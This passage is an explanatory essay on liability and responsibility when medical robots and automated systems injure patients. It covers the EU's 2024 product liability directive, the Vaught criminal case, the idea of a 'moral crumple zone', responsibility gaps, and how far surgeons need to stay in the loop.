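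Each of these causes has occurred in practice. The doctor's incomplete digoxin order in *Norton* made him liable along with the nurse. A software fault in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, contributed to massive overdoses in the 1980s. One operator in Texas saw "Malfunction 54" and pressed the key to proceed, because the machine often paused for trivial reasons. The intercom and camera in the treatment room were not working, so the operator didn't know the patient was in pain. In a case of missed alarms, a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died in 2010 after someone had switched off his heart monitor's main alarm. Ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the quieter warnings, and the hospital later paid his family $850,000.

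If the bleed would not have happened without all three failures, each one is a cause in law. How the patient collects damages depends on the jurisdiction. Suppose damages are €600,000 and a court assigns half the blame to the manufacturer and half to the hospital, which is responsible for both the order and the alarm. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from either, which can then try to recover half from the other. In some jurisdictions, including some US states, each pays only its own share, so the patient would lose €300,000 if the manufacturer were bankrupt.

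### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) helps patients who can't tell which failure hurt them. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and robots sold before then stay under the 1985 rules. Software now counts as a product. The supplier of a faulty component can be liable alongside the manufacturer that built it in, and the manufacturer stays liable for faulty or missing safety updates while these are within its control.

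In the noradrenaline case, the manufacturer could not reduce the patient's compensation on the grounds that the supervisor had also missed an alarm. The patient would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. But courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

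Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 EU court ruling on Boston Scientific pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The court held that if a group of devices has a significantly higher failure rate than normal, each device in the group can count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

The directive mostly doesn't cover hospitals, but a hospital that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that replaced the robot's planning software could therefore become liable as a manufacturer. Such a hospital should also keep logs for longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, because patients have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

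Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the laws needed to implement the directive. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress.

### Criminal blame and the moral crumple zone

Criminal liability usually requires worse conduct than a civil claim, and it tends to fall on individuals. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, used the override function on an automated drug cabinet to get a sedative. She took out a paralysing drug by mistake and injected it, and the patient died. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Vaught had missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. But overrides were common at the hospital, and the area where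 she gave the drug had no barcode scanner. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a nearby person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts stressed the pilots' errors, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling the aircraft in such conditions.

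A supervisor with three robots is in a similar position. Hospitals are supposed to name a person responsible for each infusion, but naming a supervisor doesn't protect anyone if the supervisor is across the room with another patient. The same problem arises in Utah, where a physician's name can appear on a prescription renewal that the physician never read.

The nearest human sometimes really is at fault. Vaught said she was, and a supervisor who silences an alarm to finish a phone call deserves some blame. Elish's argument is consistent with this, and it gives investigators a reason to find out what the person could have done before they decide how much blame is fair. For a robot's supervisor, they would need to know how many machines and alarms the person was handling, what the screen showed and how long there was to act. The robot's log should record all of this, because otherwise the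 only account of the workload would come from the person facing blame.

The law can also reduce a manufacturer's incentive to blame staff by requiring it to pay the patient in full, whatever the supervisor did. The manufacturer may still try to recover money from the hospital.

*Trusting robots*, a study of surgeons' liability, notes that in Switzerland, both criminal and civil law define negligence and duties of care. Swiss law generally lets members of a surgical team rely on colleagues to do their jobs properly unless there are signs of a mistake. It would be reasonable to let a supervisor rely on a properly certified robot in the same way, as long as the supervisor can see the robot's limits and recent faults.

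### Can there be harm with nobody responsible?

Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame, whereas the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a learning machine injures somebody, it can be unfair to blame any of the people involved. He called this a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it works by, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does.

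Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that programmers who gave fair warning that the weapon might choose badly are not to blame for its choice, and neither is the officer who sent it, because the officer did not make the choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for each death.

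Sparrow's conclusion doesn't easily apply to hospitals. Patients already suffer injuries for which nobody is to blame, such as a first allergic reaction to a drug, and nobody thinks doctors should stop prescribing. The patient or family mostly needs an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again. Strict product liability can provide compensation without blame, but only if the product was defective. New Zealand goes further and compensates people for treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault.

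Another reply is that somebody chose to use the robot. A hospital that knows a machine will injure about one patient in 10,000 is responsible for accepting that risk, even if it can't predict which patient. Responsibility for a risk is not the same as responsibility for a particular injury, as Matthias could point out, but it is enough to make the hospital investigate, pay and decide whether to keep using the machine.

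The gap is also smaller when people fix more of the robot's behaviour in advance. The noradrenaline robot works within the limits of its order, so people can foresee most of what it could do wrong. A surgical robot that learned from recordings, such as SRT-H, may make a movement that nobody expected. Locking its software after testing would keep it from changing in use, but would not make every movement predictable.

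*Robot Criminals* proposes to close part of the gap by holding robots themselves criminally liable. This would apply only to a robot that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons, and it would not reduce the liability of the people involved. A vein-finding machine falls far short of that standard. Convicting a more capable robot that met it would still not compensate the patient or retrain the staff.

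### Must a surgeon always stay in the loop?

Many people would avoid these problems by keeping a surgeon "in the loop" at all times. The phrase can mean that the surgeon approves each action, watches the robot and can stop it, or is only close enough to be called, and these arrangements offer very different levels of protection.

The mammogram experiment suggests that approving each action can become a formality once people trust the machine. Requiring approval can also make care worse. In Joosten's noradrenaline trial, a computer prevented low blood pressure better than staff did. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* found automated control no worse than anaesthesiologists at managing sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. Requiring a doctor to confirm every adjustment would remove much of this benefit. An anaesthetist is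 still in charge of these systems, and *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that anaesthetists still have to switch between automatic and manual modes themselves.

The case for having a surgeon present is much stronger when a robot cuts soft tissue. Bleeding can become dangerous within seconds, and the best autonomous result so far comes from eight gallbladders outside the body. For now, a surgeon who can do the whole operation by hand should be at the table, ready to take over. If a robot matched surgeons in trials on living patients and could control any bleeding it caused, a surgeon in the next room might be enough.

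Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the level of autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every movement. A hospital that puts a surgeon beside the robot should still make sure the surgeon has recently done the operation without it.
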